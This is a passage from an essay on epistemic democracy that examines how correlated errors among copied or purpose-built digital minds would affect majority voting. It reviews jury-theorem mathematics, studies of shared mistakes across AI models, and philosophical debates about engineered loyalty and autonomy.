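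That rule depends on the humans having the same margin when they are wrong as when they are right. Suppose instead that 70% of them vote correctly when the information is sound and 45% when it is misleading. A single human is then right about 64% of the time, and the majority is still right 75% of the time. Now suppose that 200 copies of a mind that is right only 60% of the time also vote. When the human majority is right, it leads by about 400 votes, so the copies cannot change the result. When it is wrong, it leads by about 100 votes, and the copies correct the result 60% of the time. The combined majority is now right 90% of the time, although each copy is less accurate than a typical human.

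It is just as possible that the opposite happens, and the public splits closely when it is right but errs by a landslide when the information misleads it. A bloc of moderate size can then only do harm, because it can overturn the close results but not the landslides. And if the copies learned from the same misleading sources as the humans, they will be wrong when their help is most needed. The epistemic case for letting in a highly competent bloc therefore depends on what it knows that other voters don't, and its overall record is only a rough guide to that.

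### How much correlation can majority rule bear?

These examples don't show how much correlation is compatible with Condorcet's conclusion that a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. The economist Krishna Ladha gave an early answer in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, which circulated in 1991 and appeared in a journal the next year. According to Kaniovski, Ladha found that both parts of the theorem hold if the average correlation between voters is below a certain limit, which gets lower as the group grows. Lundberg (2017) says the claim about very large groups holds if the average correlation goes to zero as the group grows.

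A short argument shows why, and it also gives the effective number of votes a use after all. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right votes falls below its mean, $p$, by at least $p - \tfrac12$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

If the effective number of votes grows without limit, the probability of error goes to zero. But to guarantee in this way that a majority of voters with a competence of 0.55 will be right 95% of the time, we would need 1,980 effective votes, so the correlation could be at most about 0.0005. With a competence of 0.7, 105 effective votes would be enough, and the correlation could be nearly 0.01.

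Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends Ladha's result from choices between two options to a large class of voting rules, including plurality voting and averaging numerical estimates. The theorem assumes that each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer, that the average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the population, and that the average covariance between different voters' errors goes to zero as the population grows. Under these assumptions, the probability that the outcome is correct, or as close to correct as one likes, approaches 1. Because the covariance is between errors, voters who agree because they are all perfectly reliable have zero covariance.

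Pivato also describes societies that meet the covariance condition. If each voter's errors are correlated only with those of her neighbours in a social network, the condition holds as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. Some people can still have an enormous number of neighbours, as they do in many real networks. The condition fails if, for example, every pair of people has the same fixed chance of being connected, because the average number of neighbours then grows in proportion to the population.

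Copies can be neighbours in this sense. Suppose a million people with independent judgment each make 99 copies of themselves, giving 100 million voters. Each vote is perfectly correlated with 99 others and independent of the rest, so the effective number of votes is still a million. Each original person's judgment also still has equal weight. If a larger population did the same, the average correlation would be even smaller, so Pivato's condition would hold.

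The danger comes from copying that is concentrated in a few people. When voters are equally competent and fall into groups that are identical inside and independent of each other, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of all votes that group $i$ casts. (Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is.) Take 1,001 independent voters, who are worth 1,001 votes, and let one of them make a single duplicate. The effective number falls to 1,000. If she makes 99 duplicates, it falls to 110. In an otherwise independent electorate, then, each further copy of one person contributes less than nothing, because it adds weight to a judgment that the electorate already had and so reduces the weight of all the others.

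Voting sincerely does not solve this problem. The philosopher Hawthorne defends a version of the jury theorem on the condition that people vote their own best judgment and not in alliance with a bloc or faction. Each of the 99 duplicates can vote its own best judgment, without any alliance, and they will still form a bloc.

Ladha's and Pivato's conditions are sufficient, so a majority that violates them will not necessarily fail. Suppose a bloc of identical copies stays at 5% of a growing electorate, and the rest are independent humans with a competence of 0.55. The average correlation between votes never falls to zero, yet a very large electorate will almost always be right, because the correct side's lead among the humans is larger than the bloc. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, construct a family of such cases by mixing correlated voters with at least as many others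 who are never wrong.

They also prove that the theorem fails if the average competence is less than one half plus the variance that remains in the vote share as the group grows. If the majority is nearly always right, the share of right votes almost never falls below half, which limits how widely it can vary around its mean. For voters with a competence of 0.55 who all have the same correlation with each other, the theorem fails if that correlation is above about 0.2. Below that level, whether the theorem holds depends on the kind of detail that distinguished the two minds considered earlier.

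Correlation can also be negative, and Pivato writes that epistemic democracy cannot have "too much" negative correlation. If one voter tends to be right when another is wrong, their errors cancel. Two equally large blocs of copies with opposite politics would cancel each other's votes exactly and leave the decision to everybody else. However, each side would then have a reason to make as many copies as the other, and any bloc that became larger would have the same effect as before. Pivato also cautions that correlation within factions may do more harm than the opposition between them does good.

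### What separate lives change

Copies can become less correlated as they accumulate different experiences, but the correlation must fall a lot to improve their collective judgment. In a simple model of opinion leaders described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each person copies the leader's judgment with some probability. We can treat the leader as the original mind at the moment the copies parted. On any question, each copy keeps the original's judgment with probability $a$ and otherwise forms an independent judgment that is equally likely to be right. Two votes are linked only if both copies keep the original's judgment, so their correlation is $a^2$.

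The correlation therefore falls quickly at first. It is 0.81 when the copies rely on the original for 90% of questions and 0.25 when they rely on it for half. By then the ceiling on the effective number of votes has risen from 1 to 4. But a majority vote among many of these copies may be no more accurate than the original. If the original was wrong and competence is 0.55, each copy is right with probability 0.5 × 0.55, or about 28%, so the majority is wrong too. Even with a million such copies, the majority is right 55% of the time.

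The majority can escape the original's errors only if $(1-a)p$ is more than one half, so that the copies' fresh views outvote those errors. With a competence of 0.55, the copies must have rethought more than 91% of questions. With a competence of 0.7, 72% is enough. Past that point, a large enough number of copies will almost always be right. Lower correlation between copies helps only when it comes from something they have learned, not from random noise. If identical copies who are right 70% of the time each tossed a coin on half of all questions, their correlation would fall from 1 to about 0.22, but the majority vote of a large group would still be right 70% of the time.

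For the same reason, time apart is not enough to make copies' votes independent. Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who parted twenty years ago and have since lived virtually identical lives in parallel virtual realities. Despite two decades of separate experiences, their votes could be as closely correlated as on the day they parted. He also considers minds that run a hundred times faster than a human brain. Such a copy would go through seven years of experience in less than a month, so a waiting period set in calendar time is a poor measure of how much experience a copy has had, and an even poorer measure of how varied it was.

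The model's assumption that fresh views are independent is generous. Copies with the same tastes will tend to choose the same newspapers and trust the same experts, so they may replace an inherited error with a new shared one. Even copies who have lived very differently will be misled by whatever misleads the whole public. At best, separate lives would make them about as independent as human voters. Researchers have begun to measure in present AI models whether separate training would do more.

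Copies who stay in touch may lose some of the independence they have gained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people deliberate they share their sources, which gives each of them more to go on but makes their judgments rest on more similar grounds. This could be worthwhile for copies who have spent years apart, since each would learn what the others had found out. Pivato proves that deliberation preserves the conditions of his theorem so long as no participant is too influential. A thousand copies comparing notes might meet that requirement, but not if they all deferred to the original, which would leave them with a single opinion again.

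## How alike are the judgments of present AI models?

Different AI models make many of the same mistakes, even when separate companies train them, and repeated runs of a single model share even more. Most of the research compares different models, so it provides only indirect evidence about copies. The closest thing to a set of copies is one language model answering the same question several times. Its answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

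### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families (a family is a line of models from one developer) to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "a dog is asleep on the porch" contradicts "a dog is chasing a ball". A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted a model's answer as right when it matched the label most of them had chosen.

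The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of equally similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's most common answer was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, and it was right about 94% of the time.

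Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of 1,000 language-inference items, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two responses to a request.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Independent panel (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the first test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
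| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model is a demanding standard, because identifying it requires the answer key. On the first test, the average model got 67.5% of the items right, so voting gained about 4.5 points over a typical member. But for six of the nine models, dropping that model alone would have made the panel more accurate. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped, even though Kohli used the answer key to set the weights.

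All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items and right on 290. If they had made errors independently at their average rates, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item and right on about 30. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

### The comparison with people

Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would be worth 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes on the three language-inference tests, roughly twice the figures for the models. The human panels had ten members and the model panels had nine, but with nine people the same correlations would still give about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

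For each item, Kohli formed a panel by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers of the hundred annotators, so the panels did not correspond to actual groups of people. This should give a reasonable average for randomly chosen people, but it would hide any group of annotators who habitually made the same mistakes.

The answer key is a bigger problem, because it came from the same annotators. If 80 of the 100 misread a sentence in the same way, that misreading became the right answer, and the 20 who read it properly were counted as wrong. A vote among all 100 would have been right by definition on every item, apart from ties. The human figures therefore leave out cases where most people are wrong together, which is the most damaging kind of error in a large electorate. But when the models all departed from the human consensus, each of them was counted as wrong. The comparison shows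 that people's departures from their own consensus are less alike than the models' departures from it, but not that people are twice as independent when they judge something like a sea wall, where the right answer does not depend on what most people think.

### One model, many runs

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about copies. Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing computer code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item once with randomness turned off and three times with it on. Li and Hai estimated error correlations separately for items that deserved approval and items that deserved rejection, which fits the jury theorem's definition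 of independence.

Li and Hai report latent correlations, which are not directly comparable with Kohli's figures. They assume that a model approves when a hidden score passes a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between the models' scores. This is usually higher than the correlation between their votes. For example, if two models are each right 80% of the time and their latent correlation is 0.60, the ordinary correlation between their errors is about 0.37.

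Repeated runs of one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on the others. Taking the majority of three runs of the same model barely reduced its errors. Under Li and Hai's simplest model, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of voters with a latent correlation of 0.60 would be right about 86% of the time. With a correlation of 0.84, the mean for repeated runs, the majority would be right about 82% of the time, about two points more than a single run.

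Most of these votes were one-word verdicts, which gave the runs little room to differ. Li and Hai also had five models reason step by step before judging 200 of the fact-checking items. The latent correlation between runs of the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a wide 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.98. The correlation between different models reasoning about the same task was 0.38. Reasoning therefore made the runs less alike, but by much less than switching models did.

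Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, seems to have found the opposite. In almost 75,000 samples, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when its reasoning mode was on. This held in all ten comparisons. But Althoubi measured how often two answers match when both are wrong, while Li and Hai measured how far two runs tend to be right or wrong together. Li and Hai's measure is the relevant one for an election with two candidates, because all wrong votes go to the same candidate anyway. Althoubi's matters more when there are many candidates, because copies who reasoned at length might then unite behind one bad candidate instead of splitting their mistaken votes among several.

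Scattered wrong answers also help explain why polling one model repeatedly sometimes works very well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this method raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 points, and argues that the errors must have been closer to independent than to perfectly correlated. But the answers to such problems are numbers, so there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of its runs and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten other numbers. The right answer wins easily. If only two answers were possible, the wrong one would probably win, and more runs would make that more likely.

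The method can also fail when there are more than two answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, additional samples only reinforce the wrong vote. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), for example, a version of Google's Gemini answering questions about films scored 78.54 with a single call and 77.38 with the majority of three runs. Two or more of the runs often made the same systematic mistake, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

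Varying the instructions does not seem to help much, even though copies with different lives would approach a question differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt in competition mathematics to make the errors of one model's runs less correlated by giving them different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. The paper calls the idea intuitive but wrong. The three classifiers of city council recordings, which ran on one model with different inputs, also gained little from voting.

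A change of strategy is a much smaller difference than years of separate experience. Kohli found that rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the correlation between models almost unchanged, but suggests that giving models different personas might alter it. Repeated runs start from the same trained state and normally keep nothing from earlier runs. They resemble copies who vote on the day they were made, so the results provide little evidence about copies who parted twenty years ago.

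### Hard questions or shared training?

Models can make correlated errors even if they have learned nothing from a common source, because some questions are harder than others. With enough voters, a majority will get a merely hard question right, but not one on which all the voters have learned the same falsehood.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes a similar point about disagreement. A panel may split less often than its average accuracy would predict merely because some questions are easy or its members are unequally accurate. Only a difference that remains after adjusting for both is evidence of dependence.

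Kohli tried to make such an adjustment, using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models, and it reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. With three levels of difficulty, the measure explained 7% of the panel's 22-point shortfall, and with ten levels it explained 13.5%. This suggests that hard questions are a small part of the problem. However, the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for language models, in which case Kohli's adjustment would be too small. For example, a model trained only on text could misjudge a sentence about dogs that is obvious to anyone who has seen one.

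On about half of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, the models tended to answer "contradiction" when people had not, although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions. This looks like a shared bias. But on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

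Random choice is a low standard, though, because a good test-writer makes some wrong options more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was tempting. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. People who do not know the law might fall for the same wrong options.

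In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway, then measured how much more often the pair agreed. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 the maximum, the average excess was between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the models' writing was. These figures are much less striking than the raw ones. But the correction probably removes too much, because a falsehood that all 38 models had learned would raise the expected agreement and not appear in the excess.

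If shared training were the cause, models from the same company should also be more alike, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2 points. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations only about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs within a family and pairs across families.

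Models from different companies are nearly as alike as models from the same one. One explanation is that the companies train on much of the same material, some of which other models may have written. Another is that as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are on questions that are very hard or have a mistake in the answer key. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. These studies compare models that companies had already built, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and see how much less their errors overlapped.

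Until someone does so, it would be risky to assume that digital minds from many makers would vote independently. A million separately made minds could share a mistake that no maker intended, and a law against copying would not prevent this.

### Questions without an agreed answer

All of these measurements need an answer key, which many political questions don't have, so research on open-ended requests may seem closer to an election. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests, for instance to write a motto or a metaphor. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had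 average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to the same request are bound to be more alike than responses to unrelated ones. They found that even when two responses to the same request had different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs collected by Jiang and colleagues did so two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't account for all of the similarity. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, about 80% compared time to a river. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, and they point out that Jiang and colleagues had not collected human responses for comparison. Kim and colleagues do cite a study of creative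 tasks, by Wenger and Kenett, in which language models' responses were much more alike than people's.

Similar responses are not necessarily evidence of similar errors. Tieman and Markou found about the same excess of shared wrong answers in the pairs of models whose open-ended responses were most alike in meaning (0.141) and least alike (0.139). A better predictor was how much the models' texts had in common, as measured by compressing them together and allowing for the characters they used. The excess was about half as large among the pairs with the least in common by this measure. So different opinions about art or metaphor would be weak evidence that two digital minds would make different mistakes about a flood defence.

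Even perfect data on how often models give the same political answers would not show why they agree. Which flood defence will hold back more water has a right answer, but whether to spend the money on a school instead depends partly on how much one values safety and education. If a thousand copies all prefer the school, they may share a mistake about the risk of flooding, or they may care more about education than their neighbours do. Measuring the correlation between their errors makes sense only in the first case.

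These experiments also don't measure how minds vote when they have something to lose. Nobody has shown that present models have a stake in any election, and a model loses nothing when it mislabels a sentence about a dog. None of these tests involves a shared interest like that of the copies with homes by the harbour.

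## Can a mind built to be loyal cast a vote of its own?

The companies that train today's AI models did not intend the models to repeat one another's mistakes. But a party that commissioned a million voters would want them to agree, and it could build loyalty into all of them. Many people would say that such minds do not cast votes of their own. They might mean that the votes involve no judgment about which option is better, or that the preference behind each vote belongs to the maker. Either complaint can apply to a mind without the other.

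### Votes that carry no information

Suppose a contractor who sells sea walls has built a thousand of the town's residents, and they will support the wall whatever the engineers find out about it. An outsider who knows nothing about coasts hopes to learn from the ballots whether the wall or the marsh is better. How much she can learn from a vote for the wall depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the vote is in the two cases:

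$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{vote for the wall} \mid \text{the wall is better})}{\Pr(\text{vote for the wall} \mid \text{the marsh is better})}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds that the wall is better by this ratio. An ordinary resident with a competence of 0.55 votes for the wall with probability 0.55 if the wall is better and 0.45 if the marsh is, so the ratio is about 1.22. One such vote is weak evidence, but if the residents are independent, a ten-vote lead for the wall turns even odds into odds of more than seven to one.

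Each of the contractor's minds votes for the wall with probability 1 in either case, so the ratio is 1. Because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, the outsider would learn nothing about flood defences from even a million of these votes.

The loyalty does not have to be perfect for the ratio to be 1. If a loyal mind marks the wrong box one time in twenty, it votes for the wall with probability 0.95 whichever defence is better. The ratio differs from 1 only if the facts affect the vote. Suppose the contractor did less thorough work, and the facts can still sway the minds a little. They vote for the wall with probability 0.95 if it is better and 0.85 if it is worse.

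| Voter | Votes for the wall if it is better | Votes for the wall if it is worse | A vote for the wall multiplies its odds by | A vote for the marsh multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resident | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Loyal, with slips | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Loyal, but open to some persuasion | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 3 |

A vote for the marsh from one of the persuadable minds is much stronger evidence than a vote for the wall, just as a newspaper's endorsement means more when it goes to the party the newspaper usually opposes. If a thousand such minds voted independently, we could tell almost certainly from the total whether the wall was better. About 950 would vote for the wall if it were better and about 850 if it were not, and chance variation is too small to confuse the two. But the wall wins either way under majority rule, because it needs only a little over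 500 votes.

Votes that carry no information can still decide an election. Suppose 200 completely loyal minds, who all vote against the marsh whichever defence is better, join 1,001 independent residents who are each right 55% of the time. If the marsh is better, it needs a lead of more than 200 among the independent residents but can expect a lead of only about 100, so it will almost always lose. If each defence is equally likely to be the better one, the electorate's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 50%.

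A loyal voter can still be right most of the time. If a party backs the better option on 70% of questions, the minds built to support it have a competence of 70%. An outsider who knew the party's record would have good reason to trust its choice, but she could learn that choice from its leaflets and would learn nothing more from the votes. Many people also support one party all their lives, but most of them would presumably abandon it if it did something bad enough, so their votes carry a little information.

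### Votes that repeat a leader

A maker could instead build minds that follow somebody's advice. Suppose a thousand residents always vote as the mayor recommends, and the mayor studies the evidence and is right 80% of the time. The first of their votes for the wall has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. All the information in these votes comes from the mayor, so once the outsider has seen one vote she can predict the others, and each of them has a ratio of 1 given the first. A million followers would turn even odds into four to one, while two independent voters as competent as the mayor would turn them into sixteen to one if they agreed. If the mayor had already announced her recommendation, even the first follower's vote would add no information.

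This assumes the mayor recommends what she thinks is best for the town. If she recommends whatever will keep her in office, the votes mainly show what will keep her in office.

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependence that apply both to juries and to machines that work as long as most of their components do. According to *Bridging Dependence*, one is the opinion-leader model, the same one that applied to copies who sometimes keep their original's judgment. Each voter follows the leader with probability $\pi$, and the leader is as competent as the voters.

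*Bridging Dependence* also covers leaders who are better or worse than their followers. If the leader's competence is $\hat p$, the covariance between any two votes is

$$\pi^2\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

The followers' own competence does not appear in this formula. If a maker gave the followers better judgment, the covariance between their votes would not fall unless that judgment also led them to follow less often.

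For example, suppose that the members of a very large electorate are each right 55% of the time when they judge independently, but that half the time they follow a leader who is right 80% of the time. Each voter's competence rises to 67.5%, so the leader appears to help if we examine the voters one by one. But when the leader is wrong, only about 28% of the voters are right. The majority is therefore right exactly when the leader is, which is 80% of the time, whereas without the leader it would almost always be right. The correlation between two votes is about 0.18, so however many people vote, they cast at most about five and a half effective votes.

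*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) finds a similar paradox, in which the jury theorem can fail when the leader is reliable. Voters have good reason to follow a reliable leader, but the more they follow, the less they can correct the leader's mistakes. However, if shared errors already limited the electorate to 75% accuracy, a leader who was right 80% of the time would improve its decisions.

### Can followers stay independent?

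Voters can often agree with the same leader and still be right or wrong independently of each other. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, criticizes the assumption that a common influence must violate the jury theorem's independence condition.

Estlund gives an example with two voters and a leader who does not vote. The leader is right 80% of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, as they would be if they were independent (0.6 × 0.6). In a comparison case, the voters agree with the same leader less often and are right only 55% of the time. Deference can therefore make voters more competent without making their votes statistically dependent.

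The voters manage this by departing from the leader at well-chosen times. Estlund imagines someone who follows the editorials of the *New York Times* on seven questions out of ten. If he picks the three exceptions no better than at random, he gains competence from a good newspaper but loses independence from its other readers. If he can tell when the paper is likely to be wrong, he may keep both the competence and the independence. Estlund shows that deferring to a leader at least half the time does not itself violate independence, so long as the voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Voters who always follow a leader who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can never be independent.

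The example is less encouraging for a large electorate. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. For their votes to be independent overall, they must tend to err on different questions when the leader is right, with a correlation of −0.28. At most four voters can all have that correlation with one another, because there are not enough different questions on which to err. In a very large electorate where every pair of voters is related in the same way, the votes can be independent only if each voter is about as likely to be right when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Such voters may often agree with the leader, but they are hardly following anyone. So Estlund's result does little to help someone who has built a million followers, even if they sometimes disobey.

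### Does an uncritical follower add any evidence?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what an outsider should believe when she hears many people agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether she should count how many other experts are on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Intellectually, they are "merely his clones". Their number gives the layperson no further reason to believe the guru, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when she hears it from a fourth person with the same source as the first three.

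The likelihood ratio supports Goldman if the followers would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong, but real followers may not be like that. The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's examples for it are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey made a more detailed case in 2013. Barnett sets out her case in *Belief Dependence* and then replies to it.

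Lackey distinguishes two ways of depending on someone else. In autonomous dependence, a person checks whether the source is reliable, watches for signs of error, and compares what the source says with what she already believes. In non-autonomous dependence, she just repeats what the source says. Barnett illustrates this with a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad checked her working first, his agreement is some evidence that the working is sound. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is at least some evidence that she is. Lackey agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copied blindly. But she thinks this is because blind copying is irrational, so Chad is not Beth's equal as a thinker. She sees no need for a special rule about dependent beliefs.

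Her point can affect how one should treat a congregation that votes as its pastor advises. Suppose the pastor is equally likely to be a good adviser, who is right 80% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. An outsider should begin with 65% confidence in his advice. Suppose also that each member independently decides whether to stay in the congregation, with a 0.9 probability of staying if the pastor is good and 0.6 if he is useless. If ten members have all stayed, the odds that he is good rise to about 58 to 1, and the outsider's confidence in his advice to nearly 80%. Their loyalty is evidence because they could have left. But even a congregation of ten million could not raise the outsider's confidence above 80%, since good advisers are wrong one time in five.

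Minds built to follow the pastor would have stayed in either case, so their presence would leave the outsider's confidence at 65%. Copies of one careful person are a harder case. Each may have examined the pastor's record and decided to trust him, so each would depend on him autonomously in Lackey's sense. But if they examined the same record by the same standards, their million examinations provide about as much evidence as one.

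Barnett's reply to Lackey relies on a case of this kind. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people tell it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone has equally good reason to trust their own method. A chicken walks by, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. It would be absurd to be almost certain that the chicken is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. Yet none of the millions is just repeating someone else's judgment, and each is as rational and accurate as Dawn.

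That seems to show that irrationality is not what makes extra opinions worthless. Barnett proposes instead that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who learns the second can predict the first with certainty. By this standard, a wall loyalist, a follower of the mayor and the second of two exact copies all add nothing, although their minds work quite differently. The copy may be a careful and open-minded thinker, unlike a follower built to obey, so predictability alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the follower's vote in particular.

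### Shaping a mind before it exists

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a pre-set loyalty that many people might welcome. One of their suggestions for keeping human beings safe once digital minds greatly outnumber them is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold human rights and privileges. In an election, these minds would be a bloc in favour of that cause. This is in some tension with their later warning about mass-produced minds that support any cause.

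Shulman and Bostrom then ask whether it would be wrong to engineer the preferences of new minds so precisely that the minds are sure to consent. Parents and schools routinely try to pass on values, including respect for parents and existing institutions. Hardly anyone objects to this in general, but many people would object to instilling the same dispositions by altering sperm and eggs, even if the method were safe and available to everyone. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the objection may be to detailed control by a method that bypasses the child's own mind and will. The change would be made before conception, so the child could not argue with it as she can argue with her mother about politics.

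They see two differences in the case of digital minds. First, parents can leave their child's genes alone, but a programmer may have to choose some goals for a new mind, and it might then be reasonable to choose goals with good consequences. Second, an engineered human might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered one. She might, for example, sacrifice too much out of guilt at disappointing her parents. A digital mind could perhaps be more unified, or its added preference could be weak enough not to interfere with the rest of its life.

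The lack of a default means that a maker has to choose something, but it does not show that the maker may choose a party. The maker could instead give the mind a way of forming political opinions that responds to evidence and leaves it free to change sides. Inner unity is also less reassuring in politics than elsewhere. Mixed feelings about a party often lead a voter to leave it eventually, so a maker who removed every such conflict would also remove one way the mind could come to change its vote.

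Bostrom and Shulman hold that it is not generally wrong to design AI systems with specific motivations, though some ways of doing it may be wrong. They also warn that informed consent does not reliably protect a mind engineered to give it, and they advise against creating miserable minds, even ones that would approve of having been created. If a mind would approve of its treatment whether the treatment was good or bad, neither its approval nor its vote to re-elect the government responsible is evidence that the treatment is good.

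In their paper criticizing the design of AI for cheerful self-sacrifice, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose two policies for designers who create an AI with a moral status like ours: give it self-respect, and leave it free to explore values other than those the designer would impose. The first policy would rule out a mind that gladly votes for its own mistreatment because it thinks too little of itself. The second is more demanding, since a mind could respect itself and still be unable to consider voting for another party. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) argues that people who create such a being probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. On that view, a party that builds voters who can't consider voting for anyone else wrongs those voters, whether or not it also wrongs its opponents.

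In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, or capacity to govern their own lives, even though they would be happy to serve. A mind built to vote willingly for its maker's party is not exactly a servant, and may otherwise live independently. But its maker has still made in advance a choice that citizens are supposed to make for themselves.

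### Does it matter where a preference came from?

Whether the loyal mind's preference is its own depends partly on a long-standing dispute about autonomy. On one view, autonomy depends on how a person now relates to her preferences. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes people as having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug but wish he didn't, while someone who wants to help her friends may be glad she does. Frankfurt later said explicitly that if someone wholeheartedly identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to do so. On this view, a loyal mind that reflects on its party loyalty and approves of it would have a preference of its own.

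But a maker could install the approval along with the loyalty. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes Ann, a philosopher who has become extremely hard-working through years of her own choices, and Beth, a more easygoing colleague. The dean hires brainwashers who change Beth's values overnight, and she wakes up as committed to work as Ann is. The two women now endorse their values equally, but only Ann's seem fully her own. If so, autonomy depends on how a preference was formed.

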